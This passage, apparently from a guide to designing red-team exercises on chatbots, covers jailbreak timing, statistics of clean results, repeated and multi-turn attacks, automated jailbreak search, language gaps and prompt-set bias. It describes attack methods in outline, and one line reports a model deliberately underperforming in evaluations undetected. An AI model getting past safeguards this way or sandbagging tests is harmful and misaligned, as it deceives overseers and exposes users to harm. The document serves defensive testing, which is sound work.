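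An outside institution cannot use these times directly to estimate how long it needs. A universal jailbreak is hard to find, and finding a single failure usually takes less time. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. But its testers are specialists, and it expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. AISI's testers may also have unusual access. For work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without some of their guardrails, let testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off individual protections on request. AISI does not name the models in its timed comparison, so readers cannot tell what access those testers had. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

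Newer evidence suggests that testers can still jailbreak some well-defended models within hours. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity misuse in every round of testing before the model's launch in July 2026, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and countered those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

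The research group FAR.AI measures difficulty in dollars instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked four leading models with an automated toolkit in July 2026 and divided the cost by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A universal jailbreak cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

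AISI had broken GPT-5.6 repeatedly before launch, but Timm and colleagues got a clean result in the week after launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain part of the difference. But Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which an expert with a free afternoon would use. Their result is useful evidence about a large set of ready-made attacks, but only weak evidence about what a persistent specialist could do.

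### A clean result is a censored observation

If eight hours of red-teaming produce no failure, the time to failure for that team and that system is more than eight hours. It could be nine hours or nine years, or infinite if there is no weakness to find. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Medical studies produce them too: when a five-year study ends with some patients still alive, the researchers know only that those patients survive for more than five years.

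Organisers can misinterpret censored results in two ways. They may read "more than eight hours" as "never", and so treat lasting the full exercise as proof that a system is secure. Or they may leave out the exercises in which nobody broke the system when they calculate how long systems usually last, which makes systems look easier to break than they are.

Timm and colleagues treat their clean results as censored, so their table of costs by model and type of harm lists Claude Fable 5 at ">$14.2k" in every category. They get this figure by applying the rule of three (the upper bound for clean results from the previous section) to the attacks they tried, then converting attempts into dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, says the result does not certify that the model is safe.

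The rule of three puts a lower limit on the average cost over many searches, so Timm and colleagues go too far in describing $14,200 as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every attempt had the same chance of success, about one attacker in ten would succeed for under $1,500.

Claude Fable 5 also shows how quickly people outside a developer's own testing can change the assessment of a model's safety. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after the problem was dealt with. FAR.AI's clean result came about two weeks later and applies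 to the repaired product.

### The chance of missing a weakness

To turn hours into probabilities, we need an assumption about how searches go. The simplest is that a tester has the same chance of finding the weakness in every hour, however long the search has already lasted. A tester who has been at it for six hours is then no closer than one who has just sat down. If the average time to discovery is *m* hours, the probability that a test of *t* hours misses the weakness is

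e^(−*t*/*m*)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to weaknesses of three sizes.

| Length of test | Average discovery time 10 minutes | Average 7 hours | Average 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | misses 0.2% | misses 87% | misses 98% |
| 8 hours | under 0.1% | 32% | 82% |
| 21 hours | under 0.1% | 5% | 59% |
| 40 hours | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 37% |

An hour is almost always enough for the 10-minute weakness. For the 7-hour one, a full working day still misses about a third of the time, and it takes 21 hours, three times the average, to bring the risk down to 5 per cent. (The US Government Accountability Office, which spent less than 12 hours on each chatbot, would have missed such a weakness at least 18 per cent of the time.)

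The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials. If an exercise of *t* hours finds nothing, the organisers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the average discovery time for testers like theirs is at least *t*/3. For an eight-hour exercise, that minimum is about 2 hours 40 minutes.

Under the same assumption, organisers who leave out the clean exercises will underestimate how long a weakness takes to find. Suppose they test many systems for up to eight hours each, and every system has a weakness that takes seven hours on average to find. They will break about 68 per cent of the systems, but the average time in those successful tests will be only about 3 hours 15 minutes, because it leaves out the searches that ran out of time. Dividing all the hours spent, including those on clean tests, by the number of failures found gives the correct estimate of seven hours.

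A single timed success gives only a rough estimate of the average discovery time. If AISI's 7-hour figure comes from one search, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that average runs from about 2 to about 276 hours. The comparison with the 10-minute model is more secure, because if the two models were equally hard to break, luck would produce a 40-fold gap, in one direction or the other, only about one time in twenty. Still, AISI offers the pair as an example of progress, and an institution planning its own test should not treat seven hours as typical for a well-defended model.

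### Learning and dead ends

In a real search, the chance of success changes as testers learn how the system reacts. An idea that fails in the first hour may suggest the one that works in the fifth. AISI's 7-hour attack was new, and a tester is unlikely to develop a new technique in twenty minutes. When a weakness takes a new technique to find, the chance of discovery is low at first and rises later, so a very short test is even less informative than the table suggests.

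A tester who tries the most promising ideas first becomes less likely to succeed as those ideas run out, so another four hours from the same person may add little. On a consumer product, the company may also suspend the tester's account, and setting up a new one leaves less time for attacks.

The chance of finding a weakness per hour also appears to fall when organisers do not know what kind of system they have. If they think it equally likely that a weakness takes 10 minutes or 7 hours to find on average, one hour without finding it lowers the probability that it is the 10-minute kind from 50 to about 0.3 per cent. That hour nearly rules out an easy weakness but barely changes the chance of finding a hard one. A short first session is therefore worthwhile, but it is a poor basis for predicting what testers will find in the next seven hours.

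Eight testers working for one hour each and one tester working for eight hours both use eight person-hours, but the two plans are not equivalent, because testers learn as they work and can hit dead ends. The next table uses illustrative numbers to compare the plans under three assumptions. In all three cases, the testers do not share ideas.

| How the weakness comes to light | One tester for 8 hours misses it | Eight testers for 1 hour each miss it |
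|---|---|---|
| Same chance every hour, 7 hours on average | 32% | 32% |
| Two steps, one after the other, 3.5 hours each on average | 33% | 76% |
| Only one tester in four could ever find it, in 2 hours on average | 75% | 44% |

If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one tester working for eight hours and eight testers working for an hour each are equally good plans. When the attack has two steps, such as working out what triggers a filter and then finding a way round it, eight people with an hour each mostly run out of time during the first step. When success depends on a particular idea or background, such as fluency in a certain language, a single tester may lack it, so it is better to have more people. Organisers who can use only one plan have to guess which problem is worse. Most can combine the two by having several people search separately for an hour or two, then spending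 the rest of the day on the one or two best leads.

The public event at DEF CON in 2023 was an extreme case of giving many people a little time each. If each of its more than 2,200 participants took one 50-minute slot, they spent over 1,800 hours attacking the eight models, or roughly 230 hours on each if the time was divided evenly. This is far more than most institutions can pay for, and a crowd that size brings many languages, professions and ideas. But these short sessions were not equivalent to a single 230-hour search of each model, because nobody could complete an attack that needed two hours of groundwork in one slot without using somebody else's work. The event was well suited to finding failures that an ordinary person can produce in under an hour.

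### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters as well as the number of hours. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

so an attack that works once in a hundred tries has about a 40 per cent chance of working at least once in 50. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that the chance reaches about 60 per cent after 90 tries. The attack itself has not improved at all.

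Nguyen and colleagues also tested this on a small, older model, Meta's Llama 2-7B. It complied with none of 50 harmful requests sent without a jailbreak. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at an ordinary randomness setting. A language model acting as judge found a harmful answer to half of the requests. A cruder judge, which only checked whether the reply lacked certain refusal phrases, counted all 50 as successes, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The large gap between the judges is another reason for a person to check the successes.

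A difference in the number of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. On another small model, Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewords the request with one that hides it in a story. The rewording attack did better by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. When each could produce at most five, the story attack did better by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues had also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewording attack could run, so the limit on answers may not fully explain the reversal. Two institutions that give their testers different numbers of attempts can still reach opposite conclusions about the same attack.

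The formula assumes that every request is equally hard, but in practice they differ a lot. Suppose that one attempt in ten succeeds on half of the requests in a list, and one in a thousand on the other half. The average success rate per attempt is about 5 per cent, so the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each request will succeed on 93 per cent of them. The real figure is 52 per cent, because 50 attempts are enough for nearly all of the easy half but only about 5 per cent of the hard half. Success rates on a mixed list therefore rise quickly at first and then very slowly.

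Researchers disagree about the shape of this slow rise. Earlier work on attacks that try many random variations of a prompt found that success followed a power law, a curve on which each doubling of attempts has a similar proportional effect. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success does not follow a clean power law, and that an apparent shift to faster growth at very large numbers of attempts comes from the limited size of the data sets. The dispute matters to testers who want to predict the result of 10,000 attempts from 100, because the curves can agree over the measured range and differ beyond it. Testers running a short exercise should report the result for the number of attempts they made and treat any figure for a larger number as a guess.

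Results also change when attempts respond to the system's earlier replies. Cisco compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. Success rates ranged from about 2 to 65 per cent for single prompts and from about 8 to 88 per cent for conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the rate rose from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent, but for three of Amazon's Nova models it was lower in conversations. Testers who use only one of these approaches can therefore seriously misjudge a system, and they cannot tell beforehand in which direction.

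### What automated attackers add and miss

A program can make thousands of attempts overnight, so it is an obvious addition to a two-day exercise. Timm and colleagues tested what this achieves with and without human skill. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the test requests about one kind of harm, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

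| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations worked 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But both kinds mostly succeeded against the same models and on the same kinds of harm. So an unskilled automated search is enough to show that a weakly defended system has a problem, and an expert mainly finds many more ways to cause it. The raw counts overstate how different these ways are, because many successful combinations share most of their parts. Timm and colleagues discount such near-duplicates when they estimate an attacker's costs.

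They also show how much an attacker saves by giving up early on poor ideas. In their cost model, an attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and runs the full check of 103 only if it works on at least half of them. This costs between a tenth and a fifth as much as checking every combination fully. Human testers can use the same approach in a short exercise by trying many ideas briefly and spending more time only on those that show signs of working.

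Large developers automate red-teaming on a scale that no outside institution can match. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time spent searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years. OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to find new attacks by repeatedly playing against a defending model. It is particularly good at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the system reads, such as a web page.

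Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round before launch, so automation on this scale did not make human experts unnecessary. This may be partly because many automated attacks follow a fixed plan. Timm and colleagues left out programs that adapt their attacks to the target's replies, which can be the most effective against well-defended systems, because they are too expensive to run across thousands of combinations. That limit is mainly cost. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

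Automated attackers also look only for the harms on their list, and they depend on an automated judge to recognise a success. The judge that Timm and colleagues used missed about 24 per cent of the jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, and 33 per cent of those concerning biology. Their toolkit also sent requests through the programming interface, so it did not test the accounts and other protections of a consumer app. A human tester is more likely to notice a strange reply that fits no category, or a button in the app that is missing from the plan.

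Organisers should be more cautious still when the attacker is a capable language model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to do so. Organisers should also fix and publish the computing budget of any automated attacker, as they would a human attacker's working hours. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the limits on computing changes what AI agents appear able to do. That work concerned agents' capabilities in general, but the finding probably applies to agents that attack chatbots too.

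### Choosing a length

The right length depends mostly on the attacker in the threat model. For example, the railway passenger who wants the staff discount code has one free evening, say four hours. A clean result from a tester with similar skills who also had four hours would prove very little. The table shows, with 95 per cent confidence, how high the passenger's chance of success could still be after clean tests of different lengths, assuming a constant chance per hour.

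| Clean hours of testing | Passenger's chance of success in 4 hours could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 95% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 12 | 63% |
| 17 | 51% |
| 42 | 25% |
| 114 | 10% |

The testers would need about 28 times as long as the attacker to show that the attacker's chance of success is at most one in ten. Skilled testers can need less time. If they find weaknesses five times as fast as the attacker would, 114 hours of testing falls to about 23, or three working days for one person. But nobody has published a reliable figure for how much faster experts are, so the organisers have to assume one and state it.

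The following procedure puts these points together.

1. Describe the attacker's resources in the threat model as a number of hours, a level of skill and a budget for automated tools. If many attackers are likely to share what they find, add their hours together. A hundred passengers with four hours each have 400 hours, and no short exercise can rule out success by all of them.

2. Decide whether success means a single failure or a technique that works repeatedly across many requests. A universal jailbreak takes longer to find and to confirm, so times for one are a poor guide to the other.

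3. Choose how large a remaining chance of success the institution can accept, and read off the hours from a table like the one above, adjusted for the assumed skill of the testers. If the result is unaffordable, accept a weaker claim now, or test one kind of harm thoroughly instead of five superficially.

4. Start with a short session in which several people work separately and an automated tool tries known attacks. An hour or two is usually enough to expose a system that is easy to break, and if it does, the remaining time is better spent on finding out how far the problem extends.

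5. Give most of the remaining hours to long, unbroken sessions for the most skilled testers, following the best leads. Someone who has to stop every hour may never reach the second step of an attack.

6. Time the same team on a positive control, the deliberately weakened copy from the previous section. If the testers need six hours to break a system that everyone knows is weak, a clean two-hour test of the real one means almost nothing.

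7. Set the stopping time in advance and record what the testers were doing when it came. A team that has run out of ideas and a team halfway through a promising attack both produce a clean result, but only the second has a good reason to ask for another day.

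## Choosing which systems, harms and testers to include

The products, harms and testers that organisers choose before a red-team exercise, like the language they choose, limit which failures it can find, however many hours the testing lasts.

Feffer and colleagues measured part of this effect in a 2026 study. They had a language model rewrite the instructions that five organisations had given to human red-teamers, so that they named different harms. An automated attacker then used each version to test five openly available models, which produced more than 20,000 usable results. Switching to another model typically changed the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 1.31. Switching to another kind of harm changed them nearly as much, by a factor of 1.24. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery".

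The success rate also depended on how precisely the instructions named the harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, and about 5 per cent when they named a particular poison. Organisers who tested only the poison would have thought the model much safer. The attacker and the judge were both programs, so the size of these effects may differ with human testers.

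### Famous, volunteered and mismatched systems

People tend to test the products they already know. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, by Guo, Venkit and colleagues, describes a 2023 competition, the Bias-a-thon, whose participants could attack any public generative AI tool. About 77 per cent of the entries concerned ChatGPT. Famous products are worth testing because their failures reach the most people. But finding no failures in a famous chatbot is weak evidence that a small company's app is safe, even if the app runs on the same model, because its filters may be weaker. Likewise, the Government Accountability Office's findings on four chatbots apply only to those four.

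Organisers who need a company's permission can test only the systems of companies that give it. When a company refuses, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding a weak product or just has cautious lawyers.

Organisers can also end up testing a different version from the one they intended. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit that organises public AI testing. To give each country's testers suitable models, they first looked up which languages each model officially supported. According to a footnote in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they checked Meta's Llama 3.2-1B and Cohere's Aya Expanse-8B, but the testers attacked Llama 3.1-70B and Aya 23-8B. The Llama model they tested was about 70 times as large as the one they had checked. To catch such mismatches,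 organisers should record the exact version, account type and date for every session.

### What happened to the NIST exercise

A US government exercise in 2024 relied on volunteered systems throughout. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it with Humane Intelligence through the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' account, reports that the first round took place online in September and October and was open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a television guide reveal spoilers. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven of their own applications to the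 ARIA pilot.

These harmless tasks stood in for serious ones. In NIST's (2025) instructions, spoilers represent private, proprietary or dangerous information, and the meal planner represents risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. Stand-ins let the public take part safely, and no specialist has to judge the answers. But developers put far more work into protecting weapons information than into preventing spoilers, so the failure rate for spoilers is a poor guide to the failure rate for dangerous information.

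The second round was a two-day event in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported that the organisers invited companies to donate access to their models, and that only workplace productivity products qualified. The organisers accepted systems from four applicants. WIRED later named the systems: Meta's Llama, the model-building platform Anote, a tool from Robust Intelligence (now part of Cisco) that blocks attacks on AI, and Synthesia's generator of video avatars. The organisers selected attackers from the 30 highest scorers in the online round to look for failures in six risk categories.

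They found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder. That number does not show how often office software in general fails, because every owner had chosen to take part. The direction of the bias is unclear. Confident companies may be more willing to volunteer, which would make the sample safer than average. But Kennedy and colleagues recommend such events to small firms that cannot afford their own red team, and those firms may have weaker products.

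The Decoder wrote in 2025 that the results had never been made public, reportedly for political reasons. People involved told WIRED that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. NIST published a report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, but it covers the meal, travel and television scenarios. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of the Arlington exercise without naming the owners or listing the failures. Selection can therefore continue after testing ends, because readers learn only about published exercises. Publicly committing to a publication date before testing starts would make it harder to withhold the results.

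### Harms that headlines, regulators and managers choose

Defences tend to be strongest against requests for help with biological weapons, as AISI's timings suggest, so a two-hour exercise on biology alone may find no failures even in a model whose defences against other harms testers could break within minutes. Biology may still be the right choice for a regulator worried about biological weapons, but the report should not describe the result as a finding about the model's safety in general.

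Inside companies, the choice also depends on what managers are willing to hear. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They found that red-teaming was often "the last pass" before release. Eleven interviewees placed it after the developers had built the software, and four placed it just before launch. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design means expensive rework and delay, and managers may prefer not to learn of one. After one team attacking weather-prediction software paused the sensors that fed the AI, the team's leaders ordered the attacks to stop. On another project, a manager hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders win.

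Ren and colleagues also found organisations aiming for the regulatory minimum. An engineer at an e-commerce company described its goal for complying with AI safety rules as avoiding last place: "we'll aim to be the second least". An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. Passing such a test shows that the chatbot avoids the listed words, but the chatbot could still give dangerous medical advice in polite language.

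Few of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed used research on real users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were protecting, interviewees gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to people who believe others easily. One company that did survey users learned that older people were unlikely to trust its technology again after it gave them false information.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited some participants through earlier ones, so it cannot show how common these practices are, even in China. Its findings are still a reason to ask a company that presents its own red-team results who wrote the list of harms, when testing began, and whether the testers were free to report a flaw in the basic design. Singh and colleagues point out a related limit of public events, which let people test finished systems but give them no direct say in systems still in development.

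### Languages and user groups

Red-team exercises are usually run in English, the language in which safeguards tend to work best. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* found that developers train most safety layers mainly on English data, which makes protection uneven in other languages. Exercises sometimes favour English for practical reasons. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that the organisers of one contest began requiring submissions in English on the second day because the judges had difficulty grading Japanese and Korean.

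Singapore's 2024 exercise was an attempt to correct this. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural stereotypes in four models. They had to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. In half a day they collected 1,335 successes that trained annotators accepted, 86 per cent of them with a single prompt. Prompts in regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successes and English prompts for the rest.

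The figures are shares of the successful attempts, so they don't show that the safeguards were more than twice as likely to fail in regional languages. To calculate a failure rate for each language, we would also need the number of attempts in each. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' own fluency influenced the split. The instructions may have influenced it too, since they told testers that safeguards were known to fail in non-Western settings and encouraged them to retry in their own language any prompt that had not worked in English. The figures are good evidence that stereotypes are easy to elicit in these languages, but much weaker evidence about how the languages compare.

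A later round allowed a more direct comparison between languages. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps, as a passenger might try to extract the railway's discount code. One participant needed 58 techniques and about 65 minutes to break an app in English, but the same app revealed the data when asked one simple question in Khmer. The organisers chose to publish this single example, so it cannot establish an average difference between languages, but it shows that an app can withstand an hour of testing in English and still have a weakness that is trivial to find in another language.

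User groups need the same attention as languages. A chatbot may respond differently to someone who sounds fourteen, and a free account may have different safeguards from a business one. If every tester uses an adult's paid account, they will miss these differences.

### Who does the testing

Red-teamers with similar training tend to look in similar places. One of Ren's interviewees said that staff who know how their colleagues trained a model look for the flaws that training suggests, and so walk into the defenders' traps. Low status can also make it harder for red-teamers to deliver bad news. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side.

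The Bias-a-thon shows what people without specialist training can contribute. It ran for three weeks at a US university and was open to students, academics and other staff, with prizes of up to $1,000. The 52 participants used their own definitions of bias and submitted 75 valid prompts, each with a screenshot and usually an explanation of the bias they saw. In later interviews with nine of them, most described groups that the AI left out, and some described stereotypes. One participant had asked a chatbot whether to hire a data-science student or a language model for an analyst's job. It chose the language model, which the participant considered an unjustified preference for AI.

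A screenshot may record a fluke, so Guo and colleagues turned 66 of the entries into standard tests and ran them repeatedly on several families of models at ten randomness settings. More than 80 per cent of the prompts were reproducible, and the biases fell into eight categories. Many of the prompts were ordinary requests. One participant asked for a story about an engineer being harassed at work, and the chatbot made the engineer a man. A security specialist looking for jailbreaks would probably not have thought to try this prompt.

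The competition has limits as a model for other exercises. Participants submitted only their successes, so nobody knows how many attempts failed. All the participants belonged to one university. The repeat tests used different models from most of the original entries, so they show that these biases are widespread but not that a particular version of ChatGPT had them. An institution would still need specialists to find out whether a universal jailbreak exists.

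People targeted by a stereotype may notice harms that others overlook. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) considers their involvement essential in tests for stereotypes, but also cites evidence that red-teaming is taxing and can make participants feel that they are the ones being evaluated. Organisers who recruit them should pay them properly and let them stop at any time. Large companies also look for outside knowledge, as in the Microsoft alliance with universities and regional experts that Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*.

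A test team needs a few people like the product's users as well as subject experts. One of Ren's interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot for which psychologists had recommended standard questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users often became confused or impatient when a chatbot asked the questions.

### Building a sampling frame

A sampling frame is the full list of systems, harms, languages and user groups from which the organisers draw the ones they test. Without it, readers cannot tell what the exercise left out.

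The list of systems should be based on evidence of what people use, such as survey data or purchasing records, and should include products whose owners would rather not take part. Two products that run on the same model need separate entries. The list of harms should draw on several sources, including published lists, users' complaints and the people who would be harmed. In Singapore's 2024 exercise, experts from each country named their main concerns beforehand. The Indian experts added caste and the South Korean experts added physical appearance, which a list written elsewhere could easily have missed.

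Each combination of a system, a harm and a language is a cell, so 12 systems, 8 harms and 3 languages make 288 cells. Testing each with both a free and a paid account would double that to 576, so the organisers have to decide which distinctions matter. They can remove impossible cells, such as those that pair a product with a language it does not work in, but should record the reason.

Suppose that 10 of the 288 cells hold a failure and the testers have time for 24 cells, which they draw at random. They will miss all the failures if the 10 bad cells are among the 264 that they leave out. The probability of that is

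(264/288) × (263/287) × … × (255/279) ≈ 0.41

so the chance of including at least one bad cell is about 59 per cent. Even testers who never overlook a failure in a cell they test would come away with a clean result about two times in five. They would need to draw 74 cells, about a quarter of the frame, to raise the chance to 95 per cent.

A random draw that finds no failures is still evidence about the untested cells. If none of the 24 cells drawn shows a failure, and the testers would have found any that existed in them, the organisers can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 32 of the 288 cells hold a failure. Drawing two cells from each system, instead of 24 from the whole list, ensures that every system is tested. If ten cells hold a failure, the chance of drawing at least one of them is then at least 58 per cent, and it rises to 67 per cent if all ten are in one system.

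Real testers overlook failures, especially when they have little time for each cell. The next table compares two ways to spend 24 hours of testing, again with 10 bad cells out of 288. It makes the same assumptions about searches as the previous section.

| How long a failure takes to find | Chance of finding one: 24 random cells, 1 hour each | Chance of finding one: 3 random cells, 8 hours each |
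|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes on average | 59% | 10% |
| 7 hours on average, same chance every hour | 11% | 7% |
| Two steps, 3.5 hours each on average | 3% | 7% |

Testing many cells briefly is much better than testing fewer for longer when failures are easy to find. Longer tests of fewer cells are better when an attack needs two steps, but either plan will probably find nothing. Random selection alone is therefore a poor way to look for well-hidden failures in a large frame.

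### Combining judgement with a random draw

The main argument for choosing cells by judgement is that testers have limited time and some harms matter more than others. A random draw is as likely to select rude replies from a little-used app as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot with millions of users. An experienced tester may also have good reason to suspect a particular product, and that is a strong reason to test it even if a random draw would have left it out. Organisers can rank the cells by how severe the harm would be, how many people it could reach and how weak the safeguards are likely to be.

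A judgement sample can't support statistical conclusions about the cells outside it. If experts choose all 24 cells and find no failures, the other 264 could contain none or 200. Experts may also share common biases, such as a preference for famous products and harms in the news.

A sensible compromise is to choose half the cells by judgement and draw the other half at random from the rest. Twelve cells drawn at random would include at least one of the ten bad cells about 35 per cent of the time. Suppose the twelve cells chosen by experts have an 80 per cent chance of including one. Adding twelve random cells from the remaining 276 raises the chance to about 87 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if all 24 are drawn at random. If the experts do no better than chance, the mixed plan is as likely as the fully random one to include a bad cell.

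The mixed plan gives less precise information about the rest of the frame. If the testers find no failures in the twelve random cells, the organisers can conclude only that at most 59 of the 276 cells outside the experts' selection contain a failure, again assuming that the testers would have found any failure in the cells they tested. An institution that mainly wants to find and fix problems should spend more of its hours on cells chosen by experts, while one that has to describe a whole market should spend more on cells chosen at random.

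The organisers should report results separately for the cells the experts chose as most suspect and the cells drawn at random. If the testers find failures in five of the twelve expert-chosen cells and in none of the twelve random ones, a combined figure of "failures in 21 per cent of cells" would describe neither half, and readers would probably take it as an estimate for all 288. The organisers should also publish the full list of cells so that others can see which ones nobody tested.

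## Choosing the prompts: written sets and live probing

After the organisers have chosen a product, a harm and a language, someone has to choose the prompts. Testers can work through a prompt set, which is a list of test inputs written before the exercise, or they can probe live, inventing each input in response to the last reply. A short exercise usually needs both. A written set allows a fair comparison between systems, but testers need live probing to follow up surprising answers, and they cannot repeat a live session exactly.

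### What each method can do

Suppose the same 200 prompts get the staff discount code 30 times from one version of the railway's chatbot and three times from the next. The testers' inventiveness cannot explain the difference, because the prompts did not change. Many public claims of progress depend on comparisons like this. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when a developer calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Such a claim is unreliable if the tests are poor.

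The main weakness of a written set is that it contains an attacker's opening prompt but not the follow-ups to the model's replies. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the public red-teaming competitions run by the company Gray Swan, warns that good results on fixed tests can give a "false sense of security". Gray Swan has an interest in saying so, but NIST, whose AI centre CAISI worked with the company on one competition, also values live attackers for what they find in models that already resist known fixed attacks.

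Live probing can become narrow too, because testers tend to return to whatever has just worked. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this in automated attackers that revise their attacks over many rounds. In the early rounds of one experiment, 13.4 per cent of new attacks most closely resembled an earlier success, compared with the 9.3 per cent expected if each earlier success had been no more likely to serve as a model than each earlier failure. Attacks that resembled a success also had a success rate about 13 percentage points higher, so imitating successes makes sense, but a team that does it all day may end up with many versions of the same attack.

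Developers also combine the two methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress-test the model.

### How researchers build prompt sets

Organisers with little time often borrow prompts from published collections, and so inherit the choices of the people who made them. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Adriana Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed twelve people who had created such collections and ten who had reused existing ones.

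Some people who reused an existing prompt set chose it because earlier papers had used it, which made their results comparable, and others because little else was available. They usually adopted its definition of harm too, but a few made changes. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a well-known public set, because he disagreed with their labels. Writing a new set also involves personal judgement. A team testing for stigmas asked people about them and read research papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people in the United States.

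Published sets can also provide less evidence than their size suggests, when many of their prompts reword the same few ideas. One interviewee said that BeaverTails, which has more than 100 labelled harmful actions, mostly rephrased the same actions. Another found that many prompts in AdvBench differed only superficially.

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single prompts, not longer conversations. They rarely asked who would be harmed, and tended to assess risks for people in general instead of for children or older adults. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. One interviewee pointed out that machines cannot reliably judge instructions for making poison gas, so a professional needs to check them.

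All the interviewees had a background in computer science, fifteen were PhD students, and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to the public collections that outsiders borrow than to companies' private ones. The remarks about near-duplicates are individual users' impressions. Before relying on a borrowed set, organisers should read a sample of it and count the distinct ideas.

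### Prompts that worked once

Testers with only two days naturally prefer prompts that have already worked. One interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* looked for attacks in real conversations and kept only those that got replies a safety classifier had marked as harmful. This is a reasonable way to collect attacks, but it makes them look more reliable than they are.

Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 10 per cent chance of success. About 100 will work. If the testers keep only those, they have a set with a recorded success rate of 100 per cent. But each prompt still has a 10 per cent chance, so only about ten will work when somebody runs the set again. Requiring two successes in a row does not help. About ten of the original prompts would pass, and about one of those ten would work on a third run.

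This can make a useless repair look very effective. If the railway's supplier adjusts a filter between the two runs and the adjustment has no effect, the success rate still falls from 100 to about 10 per cent. The supplier could then believe, and report, that it had eliminated nine-tenths of the problem.

Real prompts differ in strength, so keeping the ones that succeed usually improves a set. The table shows the effect on three collections of 1,000 prompts.

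| Original 1,000 prompts | Prompts kept after one run | Success rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|
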